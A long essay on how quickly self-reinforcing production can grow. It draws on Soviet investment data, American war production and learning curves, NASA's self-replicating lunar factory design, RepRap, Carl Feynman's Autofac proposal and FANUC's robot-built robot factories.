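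*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) extended the analysis to the whole economy from 1950 to 1987 and found an elasticity of 0.37. Easterly and Fischer calculated that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world for a country with its levels of investment and education. Japan and South Korea had also accumulated capital faster than output, so they concluded that the Soviet Union's problem was its low elasticity.

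*The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found an error in the equation behind this estimate. As *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017) explains, the equation made the level of technology jump from one decade to the next, when only its growth rate should have changed. Correcting the error raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75, with a much wider margin of uncertainty. In the corrected estimates, technical progress fell from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity in a modified model. Saul's own replications gave elasticities from 0.37 to 0.69, depending on the data.

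The estimated elasticity also depends on the level of analysis. Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, studied five branches of Soviet industry separately and found that an elasticity of 1 fit all of them except food processing. So the low figure for the whole economy may not reflect any technical difficulty in replacing workers with machines.

More direct evidence points to a shortage of workers. The share of first-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan reported that 10–12% of new plant and equipment stood unused because there was nobody to run it. That was a serious waste, but almost 90% of the new capital was still in use. The shortage alone therefore seems too small to explain why capital grew so much faster than output.

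Allen mostly blames bad investment. From the 1960s, planners put more money into modernising old factories, although Gosplan's own studies found that adding steel capacity at an old works cost 55% more than building on a new site. Modernisation did not save labour either, as factories in the Russian republic that received this money in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%. Planners also spent heavily on remote Siberian mines and oil fields so that the country could supply its own raw materials. Allen argues that such waste made the elasticity look low, because capital rose while output barely grew.

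Japan is his main comparison. In 1950 it was poorer than the Soviet Union, with output per head of $1,873 against $2,834 (in 1991 dollars). Both countries raised investment to more than a third of output by 1989, when Japan had almost twice as much capital per head. Japan's output reached $17,757 per head, compared with $7,078 in the Soviet Union, which is evidence that capital accumulation does not inevitably run into a shortage of workers and stall growth. Japanese steelmakers built nine large new works on the coast and imported cheap ore and coal.

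Many specialists blame incentives for the fall in productivity. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and installing a new process slowed production for a while. A factory that far exceeded its target could also expect a higher one the next year. Allen and others object that these rules had existed for decades, so they cannot explain a sudden fall around 1970. But the decline may have been gradual. Beare's corrected figures show technical progress slowing from the 1950s onwards, and *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* reports that productivity growth peaked at 2.8% a year in that decade and then declined steadily. This fits the incentive explanation much better, since rules that discourage new technology do more damage once a country has finished copying what others already use.

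Defence spending is a weaker explanation for the slowdown. It rose from 12% of output in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s, but Allen calculates that investing the difference would have raised the investment rate only from 36% to 40%. He thinks the loss of engineers and laboratories to military work did more harm, and could account for over half of the slowdown if it caused the whole fall in productivity. Easterly and Fischer found only a modest effect from defence. According to the blog Nintil, they also argued that civilian research had grown substantially between 1959 and 1984.

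### What would change with full automation

With full automation, an economy's workforce would no longer be fixed, because factories could build the operators as well as the machines. This would end the kind of labor shortage that left Soviet machines idle, and the diminishing returns from adding machines to a fixed number of workers. Feldman's assumption that new plant never lacks workers would then be close to true. If people still had to do some essential tasks, automation would only postpone the shortage.

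The Soviet record gives much less reason to think that the other limits would disappear. Between 1975 and 1985 the oil industry's capital stock grew by a factor of 2.4 and its workforce by a quarter, yet output rose by only about a fifth. (This rise is calculated from the 21% fall in productivity in Allen's table, which his text mistakenly gives as a fall in output.) In coal, 62% more capital and a quarter more workers produced only 4% more output. Both industries had added workers as well as machines, but their best deposits were running out, and robots would have had to work the same deposits. Automation could have made drilling and digging cheaper, but each tonne would still have required more drilling or digging than before.

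After fifty years of reinvestment, the Soviet Union still could not produce everything its industry needed. Its gas programme required 21,000 km of wide steel pipe for six new pipelines, and the country imported almost all of it because building the mills to make it would have taken too long.

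## American war production, 1940–1945

After the United States began to rearm in 1940, a lack of customers or money soon stopped being the main limit on what its factories produced. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, according to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), a study of wartime costs. The war is therefore a good test of how fast production can grow when a government will buy nearly everything its factories can make.

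### Machine tools, the first bottleneck

Arms plants could not start work until they had lathes, milling machines and grinders, and in 1940 there were not enough of these tools. Time magazine reported that the machine tool industry was the first that anyone in Washington called a bottleneck. The toolmakers were mostly small family firms whose skilled workers built each machine largely by hand. Together they sold $100–150 million of tools in a normal year.

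American machine-tool builders' sales were about $200 million in 1939. They rose to $450 million in 1940 and $775 million in 1941, according to trade association figures in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, and peaked at $1.54 billion in 1942, according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952). Output therefore doubled about once a year, compared with every three years in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and every six years in nineteenth-century America. These are dollar values, so price rises account for some of the increase.

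The toolmakers had a head start, because European governments had been sending them large orders since September 1939. They also expanded their workforce from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, while deliveries rose about fourfold, according to Time's *Manufacturing*. Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland firm, increased its output from 80 machines a month in 1939 to 300 in mid-1941 and 750 in mid-1943, by which time it was running a second plant.

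At first, toolmakers supplied both car makers and arms makers. In early 1941 Edward Stettinius, who set priorities at the government's Office of Production Management, told toolmakers to stop supplying civilian industry from 2 March, though Time noted that his order was officially a "request". By May the office's director, William Knudsen, wanted every toolmaker to run three shifts a day, seven days a week, according to the newspaper report *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941). He also tried to persuade draft boards to leave skilled workers in their jobs.

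Officials later ranked contracts by urgency, so a toolmaker with several orders for the same machine knew which customer to supply first. From March 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the industrial effort, also told buyers to favour firms that needed the least new machinery. The board asked toolmakers for $2 billion of tools that year, and they fell short by almost a quarter.

New tools took a long time to affect the fighting. *Time* magazine calculated in 1942 that most of the weapons then in use came from plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found a similar delay in aircraft plant records, where spending on buildings produced working floor space about nine months later. With a construction lag of nine months to a year, a production loop had time for only three or four rounds between 1939 and 1942.

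The government did not want the loop to run longer. Once the arms plants had their tools, they needed fewer new ones, so machine tool output peaked in 1942 and aircraft output peaked two years later. This is the order recommended in Feldman's model, capital goods first and then final products, but the United States completed it in about five years.

### Willow Run and the Liberty ships

Before the war, aircraft companies built planes to order and almost by hand. Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, visited the Consolidated Aircraft factory in San Diego and thought its workers put a plane together the way a tailor fits a suit. Consolidated had designed the B-24, a four-engined bomber, and Ford proposed to build it on an assembly line at a rate of one an hour.

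Ford broke ground for its plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941, and the plant completed its first bombers about a year and a half later, in the autumn of 1942. It took roughly as long again to approach its production target. In 1944 its monthly output peaked at more than 400 bombers, about one for every hour the line ran. A production loop built from plants like Willow Run would have had a construction lag of well over a year, followed by another year or more of partial output.

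Ford blamed some of the delay on design changes. Car makers shape metal with heavy dies, which are cheap to use but expensive to replace, so the method works best when the product stays the same. The air force kept asking for changes as it learned from combat. Eventually it bought standard planes from the factories and sent them to separate modification centres, where other workers fitted whatever each unit needed.

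Other aircraft companies also adopted assembly lines, with advice and managers from the car industry. The aircraft industry made fewer than 6,000 planes in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, according to the trade journal American Machinist, while its workforce grew from under 47,000 to 2.1 million. Employment therefore rose much faster than the number of planes. This comparison understates the industry's efficiency because the planes of 1944 were far larger, but production still required a great many workers.

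Liberty ships were cargo ships built to one simple design at yards around the country. The yards welded large sections on land and then joined them on the slipway. The first ship took about eight months to build, and within two years the average was about six weeks. American Machinist puts total merchant shipbuilding at about one million tons in 1941 and 19 million in 1943.

### How much a sudden shock speeds up growth

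Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, compared six products for which demand suddenly jumped. For each, they estimated the factor by which yearly output grew before and after the shock. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
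|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

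Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, which include the fighters, both kinds of tank and the shells, shocks multiply the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For example, output growing by 20% a year has a growth factor of 1.2. After such a shock, the factor would be between about 1.7 and 2.6, and output would double every 9 to 16 months. Denain and Rivière use this range of 1.4 to 2.2 to project robot production.

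Synthetic rubber production grew much faster because the industry started from almost nothing, but it still took four years to build. The drone figures are harder to interpret. Ukrainian workshops went from making a few drones by hand to more than two million a year, which looks faster than 32% annual growth. Any worldwide total that includes other kinds of drone would hide most of that increase.

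Six cases are too few to set firm limits, and people remember these six partly because production grew. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the range is too high or too low for robots. A robot that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any wartime product. But a robot company cannot order a car factory to make robots, the way a wartime government can order one to make tanks.

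Much of the wartime speed came from moving resources between industries. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a National Defense University study, reports that total American output grew 52% between 1939 and 1944. At that rate the economy would have doubled in a little over eight years, while tank output was doubling in six months. Tank makers could grow so quickly because they took over factories, steel and workers from other industries. Industries could not all grow that fast at once by taking resources from one another.

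### How much of the gain came from experience

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described the learning curve in 1936 and estimated that the cost of an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, a plane that first costs 100 costs 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and 51 after three. Wright ran American aircraft production during the war, and the government used his curve to negotiate contracts.

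If experience itself caused these savings, a firm with a large early lead in orders would have a lasting cost advantage. But costs could also fall because equipment improved or technology advanced generally while firms gained experience. Three studies have used evidence from the war to separate these explanations.

Liberty ships were once the textbook case of learning on the job, because the yards needed fewer hours to build each successive ship. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used wartime records from the National Archives to add data that earlier researchers had lacked on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the ships. The estimated effect of experience shrank once he accounted for equipment. Lafond and colleagues summarise his result as showing that extra capital produced most of the improvement. Some of the remaining gain came from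 building lower-quality ships.

The effects of added equipment and experience are easy to confuse. Economists often assume that output per worker rises with the cube root of equipment per worker. Under that assumption, doubling equipment per worker cuts the hours needed for each ship by 21%, almost exactly what Wright's curve predicts from doubling experience. A yard that added cranes and welding machines as it built more ships would therefore seem to be learning even if its workers learned nothing.

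Thompson's result partly supports the case for production loops, because it means that new capital goods accounted for much of the productivity growth. But it also weakens the case for a lasting lead, since a rival can buy cranes more easily than it can acquire years of experience.

Lafond and colleagues compared the effects of production experience and the passage of time on costs. In peacetime, output usually grows at a steady rate, so experience and time rise together and researchers can't separate their effects statistically. Lower costs also attract more buyers, so it is hard to know whether experience reduced costs or lower costs increased experience. During the war, orders depended mainly on military needs rather than cost. They rose, levelled off and fell, so experience no longer grew in step with time.

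Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and then dropped sharply, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling. This suggests that low costs did not depend on a high rate of production.

The researchers then ran the same comparison on three much larger sets of data:

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Fall per month from time alone | Share of total fall due to time |
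|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ship and vehicle series | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The study concludes that experience and time mattered about equally. A simple calculation from the labour data that ignores time gives Wright's familiar 20% fall for each doubling of cumulative output. For the 523 products, which are much more varied, the fall due to experience is only about a fifth as large. The estimate from contract prices is the least reliable, and the effect of experience disappears from it if each branch has its own time trend.

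Ilzetzki questions whether even this half of the gain came from experience. He studied monthly records from 204 production lines at 61 aircraft plants, where a line is one model made at one plant. The lines that built up the most experience had already been more productive in the preceding year. The government may have given more orders to its best plants, in which case productivity caused the experience.

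To get around this, he predicted each line's orders from what other plants were making. If the air force suddenly needed more bombers, a typical bomber line would get more work however good it was. He found that a 1% rise in demand increased productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by about a third of a percent within a year. If that also held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would make it about a quarter more productive.

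The gains were largest in plants with the least spare capacity. Ilzetzki compared plants that used their buildings and machines for more hours than the median early in the war with plants that used them less. After the same rise in demand, output per hour grew 60% more in the busier plants, and productivity grew twice as much. Those plants were more likely to introduce assembly lines, and within six months they had outsourced about 10% of their production hours. They also kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did elsewhere. The busier plants were older on average, but the difference remained when Ilzetzki controlled for age.

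The two studies disagree about whether experience or current output matters more. Lafond and colleagues find that current output has almost no effect once they allow for experience and time. Ilzetzki finds that the effect of experience soon fades once he allows for current output. He warns that experience and current output are hard to separate, because a line that is making a lot now has usually made a lot recently. The disagreement matters for competition because, if past production lowers costs, the firm that started first has an advantage that later entrants need years to match. If costs fall because of pressure to fill orders, any firm with more orders than it can easily handle may improve quickly, even a new one. Ilzetzki better accounts for how the government chose plants, but Lafond and colleagues cover many more products, so the role of experience remains uncertain.

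### After the orders stopped

Manufacturers kept only part of the wartime savings. The government paid most aircraft companies their costs plus a fixed fee, and by the end of the war the law limited their markup to 4%. The government also reopened contracts when costs turned out lower than expected, which saved about $3 billion across 118,000 contracts. Most aircraft makers earned lower profit margins than they did before or after the war.

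The effect of war production on postwar productivity is disputed. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculated that productivity across all manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year over that period, or about 9% in total. Comparing two peacetime years avoids most of the difficulty of valuing tanks and bombers. He found a steeper fall during the war itself, of 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945.

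Field's result is compatible with rapid improvement on individual production lines. Factories lost much output when they switched to unfamiliar products in 1942, and again when the military changed its orders in 1944. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) quotes his account of firms hoarding materials and stopping work when parts ran short. Learning raised productivity between 1942 and 1943, but by less than productivity had fallen the year before.

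After the war the factories stopped making most of the goods they had learned to make. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), Field argues that wartime skill in mass-producing ships and planes therefore had little value in peacetime. Ford left Willow Run in 1945, and a new company, Kaiser-Frazer, moved in to make cars. In his reply to critics, *The economic consequences of US mobilization for the Second World War*, Field names the economist Robert Gordon as a continuing sceptic of his argument. Ilzetzki also found one lasting benefit among the plants that had been most stretched, where those that built the most planes filed more patents in the following decade.

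Toolmakers lost almost their entire market. The government sold its surplus machine tools for a fraction of their original cost, so manufacturers had little reason to order new ones. The Senate committee heard about the Des Moines University of Lawsonomy, a small religious college in Iowa that had reportedly paid $4,480 for 62 tools that cost the government $204,000. According to its records, the college later sold 36 of them for $152,500. By 1950 Warner & Swasey was making 15 machines a month, down from 750.

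The industry had also lost much of its capacity to expand. When the Korean War began in June 1950, machine tools became a bottleneck again, and some manufacturers had to wait 15 months or more for them. Warner & Swasey hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of 1950, but it had only 600 production workers to train them, and its efficiency measure fell from 90 to 57. The new machines were also more complicated. A lathe made by Bullard, a Connecticut toolmaker, had about 300 parts during the Second World War, and its successor had about 850. After the government gave toolmakers first call on materials and let them charge more, output recovered from $48 million in July 1951 to $86 million the following January.

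Later research on aircraft suggests that skills can fade quickly even when a firm stays in business. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that a commercial aircraft maker's experience lost value over time, so its costs did not fall steadily as it built more planes. Ilzetzki gives Benkard's estimate of the loss as 5% a month, which would leave 54% of the experience after a year. Some of the remaining experience carried over to the company's next model. On these figures, a firm that stopped production for two years would lose most of its advantage. Lafond and colleagues found weaker signs of forgetting in the wartime data, where allowing for it improved their results only slightly.

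Evidence on whether firms learned from each other is also mixed. Lafond and colleagues found that experience with one product did not consistently benefit others. They cite one study of wartime shipyards that found only mild learning between yards, and another that found it could be important, depending on how it is measured. They also cite Bahk and Gort, whose results suggest that much of what looks like industry-wide learning comes from newer machines.

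Some toolmakers may have tried to keep their knowledge from spreading. In 1951 the government arranged for Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, to build 757 lathes to Bullard's design for Bullard to sell. The Senate committee heard allegations that Bullard had deliberately delayed the work because it feared creating a major competitor. Bullard denied this, and Air Force officials said they had seen no sign of it. The government cancelled the contract in February 1952, a few weeks before Fisher was due to deliver its first lathe.

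## Designs for a factory that copies itself: NASA's lunar study, RepRap and later work

American toolmakers during the war could expand only as fast as they found and trained workers. Since then, engineers have designed factories that would copy themselves without workers, mostly for use in space, where sending people is expensive. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) acknowledges that nobody has built one. The designs are still useful because the engineers tried to list everything a new factory needs, which gives much more detailed figures for closure than the historical cases do.

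### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, who had earlier modelled how fast an economy can grow, asked whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. A common objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

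Von Neumann avoided this problem by having the machine use its instructions twice. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the scheme. The machine moves around a stockroom of loose parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and puts it back if not. Once it has the right parts, it joins them. The finished copy has a blank tape, so the first machine copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. It can copy the tape symbol by symbol without following the instructions, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Living cells similarly read DNA to make proteins and separately copy the DNA.

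Von Neumann later proved mathematically that a pattern on an imaginary grid of squares can build a duplicate of itself. Each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its neighbours. The proof answered the logical objection but not the practical one, which is that the machine in the stockroom is given its parts and does not have to make them.

How much a self-copying machine achieves depends on what it starts with. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of finished robots that each lack only a fuse. A working robot that plugs a fuse into its neighbour has in a sense reproduced, but whoever built the neighbour did nearly all the work.

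### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory that would start from lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon, unpack into a disc 120 metres across and make another 100 tonnes of its own equipment each year. The team chose both numbers in advance. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and a year seemed a reasonable time for one round. The team then estimated how much equipment the factory would need to meet that target:

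| Part of the factory | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Robots that melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant that extracts elements from soil | 15–76 |
| Equipment that makes parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| **Total** | **63–146** |

The target of 100 tonnes falls inside this range, which the team took as a tentative sign that the design could work. But the lower total is an underestimate, because it includes only 137 kg for making parts. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF is the Lunar Manufacturing Facility), estimates that the computer chip plant alone would weigh 7 tonnes.

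The team's main estimate of the power needed was 1.7 megawatts, within a range of about 0.5 to 11.5. A 15%-efficient solar roof covering the whole disc would produce about 2.4 megawatts in full sunlight, enough for the main estimate but only a fifth of the highest one. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the same design at a conference, called its figures "only crude estimates".

The planned year is a working year. The study's growth table counts a working year as two calendar years, probably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. The seed would also need a working year to set itself up. Five robots would take that long just to lay the floor, according to calculations in another appendix, *LMF Paving Robot Subsystem*.

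The study gives two forecasts of growth after that:

| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, slower forecast | Factories, faster forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 36.9 million |

In the slower forecast, each factory spends a year building its own copy, and the copy does nothing until it is complete. In the faster forecast, all the factories work together on the next copy and new equipment starts work at once, which cuts the doubling time from 1 working year to about 0.69.

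The study's most striking claim, that output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten years, holds only under the faster forecast and if those are working years. With simple doubling, output would be 51,200 tonnes a year after twenty calendar years. The text also gives a figure of more than 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 working years, but the study's table lists 3.7 billion.

### Why the last few per cent is hardest

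Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three kinds. A factory has *matter closure* if it can make all its own materials and parts, *energy closure* if it can generate all the power it needs, and *information closure* if it can control all the work itself. A lunar factory with its own mines and solar cells but operators on Earth could have matter and energy closure without information closure.

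The NASA team aimed for 100% closure of matter and energy, including chips made on the Moon, according to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The figure of 90–96% self-sufficiency sometimes given for the NASA factory comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. Those factories would have imported the remaining 4–10% as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

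One obstacle to full closure is that some elements are rare. For each element, the team calculated R, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to make one kilogram of new factory:

R = share of the element in the factory / (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

If an element makes up 1% of the factory but only 0.01% of the soil, R is at least 100. The same soil can supply the other elements too, so the element with the highest R determines how much the robots must dig. The team compared three lists of materials:

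| Materials the factory uses | Elements | Soil per kg of factory, full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Those used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simplified list of American consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Those in the lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three lists reach 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil, so most of the digging would be for the last tenth of the materials. The lunar design needs much less soil because it avoids rare elements, but its machines might work less well than machines built from the full range of materials.

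Parts pose a second problem, because the machines that make them have parts of their own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires extra machinery that adds m new kinds on average. Those new kinds need machinery too, so the total is 1,000 / (1 − m), which is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Chips are especially difficult to make because they need very pure chemicals and specialised equipment that a simple factory would use for little else.

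The NASA team never showed that its list of parts would end. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* roughly estimates that the seed would have about a million parts, assuming that the average part weighs 100 grams. A full list would have taken tens of thousands of hours to compile, so the team argued that four processes could make most common kinds of part: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, extruding fibres and cutting with lasers. A single casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds throughout the working year.

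The study suggests that importing the last 5–10% of a factory may be cheaper than making it. At 95% closure by mass, each 100-tonne copy needs 5 tonnes from outside. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so the 1,023 new factories need about 5,100 tonnes of imports. Shipping those factories whole from Earth would take 102,300 tonnes, about 20 times as much.

But the imports have to double as often as the factories do, and the tenth doubling alone needs 2,560 tonnes. If rockets could deliver only 50 tonnes a year, the Moon would gain ten factories a year no matter how many it already had. A factory on Earth would face the same limit if its chip supplier could not expand. The supplier could also charge a high price, since 5% of a factory's mass may account for a much larger share of its value.

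### What people have built

Engineers had built simple self-copying machines by the late 1950s, but these worked only in special surroundings. The NASA team proposed working up to a full factory in stages. A robot would first assemble a copy from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same to prove it worked. Later versions would start from metal bars and sheets, and the final one from ore.

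The best-known attempt since then is RepRap, an open-source project that began in Britain in 2005 to design a 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. RepRap printers could make plastic brackets and gears, but their motors, electronics and metal rods came from ordinary suppliers. Hackaday's *Machines That Build Other Machines* (2016) reports that after a decade of work, no RepRap could truly build itself. The project did help create a large community of people who designed and improved 3D printers.

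RepRap gave its designs away, so its founders had little chance of keeping the gains from self-copying. By 2016 it was usually easier and cheaper to buy a printer than to build one. A factory that specialises in printers can buy parts in bulk and use faster methods than printing, so it can make printers for less than a machine that slowly prints some of its own parts. Self-copying has a better chance of being profitable on the Moon, where the alternative is an expensive rocket launch.

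Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, went further and wrote that factories where robots build robots had never existed. This is true of factories that make everything they need, but it is too strong if building includes assembly, because robots already assemble robots at KUKA's factory in Guangdong.

### Designs that rely on imports or people

*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure requires a factory to make all its components and all the tools that make them. Some designers have tried to simplify the machine until this is possible. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts with a list of materials available on the Moon and designs the main components so that a 3D printer can make them. Other designers accept lower closure from the start.

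Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, simulated four robots that turn an asteroid into a space station. After twelve years, the simulation has 3,000 robots and more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment. The robots make their frames and legs from asteroid material, using tools that resemble those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The original shipment from Earth includes several thousand circuit boards, so the robots do not need regular deliveries, but they stop multiplying when the boards run out.

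Closure can also rise over time. One plan for lunar industry would land about 12 tonnes of equipment over some 20 years, starting with machines that people operate from Earth. Each generation of machines would make more of its own parts until the industry needed nothing from Earth. By then it would have at least 156 tonnes of equipment, thirteen times what had been landed.

People would stay in charge of Shubov's "guided" factory throughout its growth. It would make simple machines from local materials and import the most complicated ones. Operators on Earth could probably run a factory on the Moon, but one on Mars or Mercury would need astronauts.

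This avoids having to automate every decision, but the staff must grow with the number of factories. If ten people ran the first factory and each new one needed as many, ten doublings would require more than 10,000 people. The loop would then run into the same kind of labour shortage that left Soviet machines idle.

Shubov also shows why the speed of individual machines is a poor guide to doubling time. He calculates that most industrial machines take only a few days to process their own mass of material. But a pipe-making machine can't make another pipe-making machine by itself. That requires a system to shape and assemble all the parts, which Shubov thinks could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years to design.

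### Carl Feynman's machine shop

A machine shop on Earth can buy whatever it cannot make. The engineer Carl Feynman used this to propose a much smaller production loop in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong. His "Autofac" is a metal box about a metre across that weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and small machine tools. An AI model in a data centre runs it and asks people for help when it gets stuck. The box builds a copy of itself from 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other supplies.

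Feynman first estimated how long a person would take to copy an ordinary machine shop. He added up the prices of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. This came to about a year's work for one machinist, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. The estimate may be too high, because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. Feynman acknowledges that it may also be too low if toolmakers use specialised equipment that he forgot to include.

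He then argued that a smaller shop would be faster. Suppose everything shrinks to a fifth of its length, width and height. Each part has 1/125 of its original volume. The cutting tool moves at the same speed, but its cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so it removes metal 1/25 as fast. Each job therefore takes a fifth of the time. Robots can work around the clock, which Feynman counts as a fourfold gain, but he expects them to be clumsy and doubles the time to allow for that. This gives

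1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years,

or about five weeks. Ten doublings would fit into a year, so one box would become about a thousand.

The argument works best for cutting metal. Carl Feynman notes that electric motors and ovens do not shrink as well as other equipment. Inspecting parts and recovering from mistakes may not get five times faster, because deciding what to do takes some of that time. His father, the physicist Richard Feynman, had proposed in 1959 that machine shops could build ever smaller machine shops, an idea that Freitas and Merkle trace in their history. In Carl Feynman's plan, the boxes instead multiply while they are small and then build larger versions.

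By weight, the supplies would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. All of it would come from outside at first, so the loop would only shape and assemble parts. Feynman would later add wind turbines and a steel mill, leaving a "starter pack" of about a kilogram that includes the electronics.

He imagines a billion boxes on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. They would need about a million tonnes of starter packs, half of them in the last five weeks. At 3 kilowatts each, the boxes would use 3 terawatts of electricity, nearly as much as the whole world generates.

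Several readers thought Feynman had underestimated the starter pack, and he agreed that its contents are worth far more per kilogram than the steel. One of them thought a remotely controlled version had been technically possible for decades but was not economically competitive.

Another reader pointed out that machine shops use up drill bits and cutting tools made of carbide, a very hard material. Feynman replied that the box could make its own from hardened steel and sharpen them when they wore down, as older workshops did. The reader objected that industry switched to carbide because it was cheaper overall, so giving it up would make the box less efficient. This objection is strong on Earth, where the box must compete with factories that can buy the best tools. Feynman wanted to avoid repeating the failure of Soviet industry, much of which, he wrote, turned expensive resources into less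 valuable products.

A reader who had worked in automated machining described a company that spent more than a decade trying to remove people from production. Its machines could often run unattended for six hours or more, but they still needed people, and some needed frequent attention. Other readers doubted that the AI models of 2024 could plan such long jobs. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks on computers, but an Autofac must also clear tangled metal shavings and notice when a part has slipped.

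Feynman had a good answer to the worry that each copy would be less accurate than the last. The boxes could restore precision in every generation by using the early toolmakers' methods. He also accepted that the route that succeeds might well be one in which humanoid robots instead gradually replace the workers in existing factories, including those that build the robots.

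## Robots built by robots: FANUC and its competitors since the 1980s

FANUC, a Japanese company, makes robots, machine tools and the controllers that run both. It has used its own products in its factories for more than four decades, and no other firm has used robots to build robots for so long. The products form a production loop in which controllers steer machine tools, the machine tools cut parts for robots, and the robots load the machine tools and assemble motors for more robots.

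FANUC developed its first robot in 1974, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Major milestone* (2023). In 1980 it opened a factory near Mount Fuji where machines cut metal overnight with almost nobody there. Cooper's *Brother Robot*, a 1981 newspaper article, describes 30 robots, a staff who worked eight hours a day, and one employee who watched by video the rest of the time. It puts output at 350 robots a month. But The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1983 that FANUC was about to double its output to about 185 a month, so the earlier figure was probably a target or included other machines. By 2002, FANUC had groups of machine tools and robots that could run for 720 hours, or thirty days, without people, according to its *Integrated Report 2025*.

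### Inside the factories

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* gives the company's own account of each stage:

| Stage | How FANUC does it |
|---|---|
| Casting motor parts | Robots cast the parts, unload them and remove rough edges |
| Machining parts for robots and machine tools | Robot cells run without people for long hours, including nights and weekends |
| Assembling motors | Mostly automatic, from fetching parts to packaging |
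| Assembling servo amplifiers, which power the motors | Robots do every step, from fitting circuit boards to testing |
| Finishing robots | Assembled robots travel automatically to a test area and run continuously before inspection |
| Assembling machine tools | Robots build the tool changers; people and robots together build spindles and heavy units |

Machining needs the least human attention. In June 2024 FANUC moved all its motor-part machining into one new factory, where an automatic warehouse supplies the metal and robots load the lathes. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes the process as automatic from the supply of materials to shipping. Machines even top up the cutting fluid and change the jaws that grip the metal.

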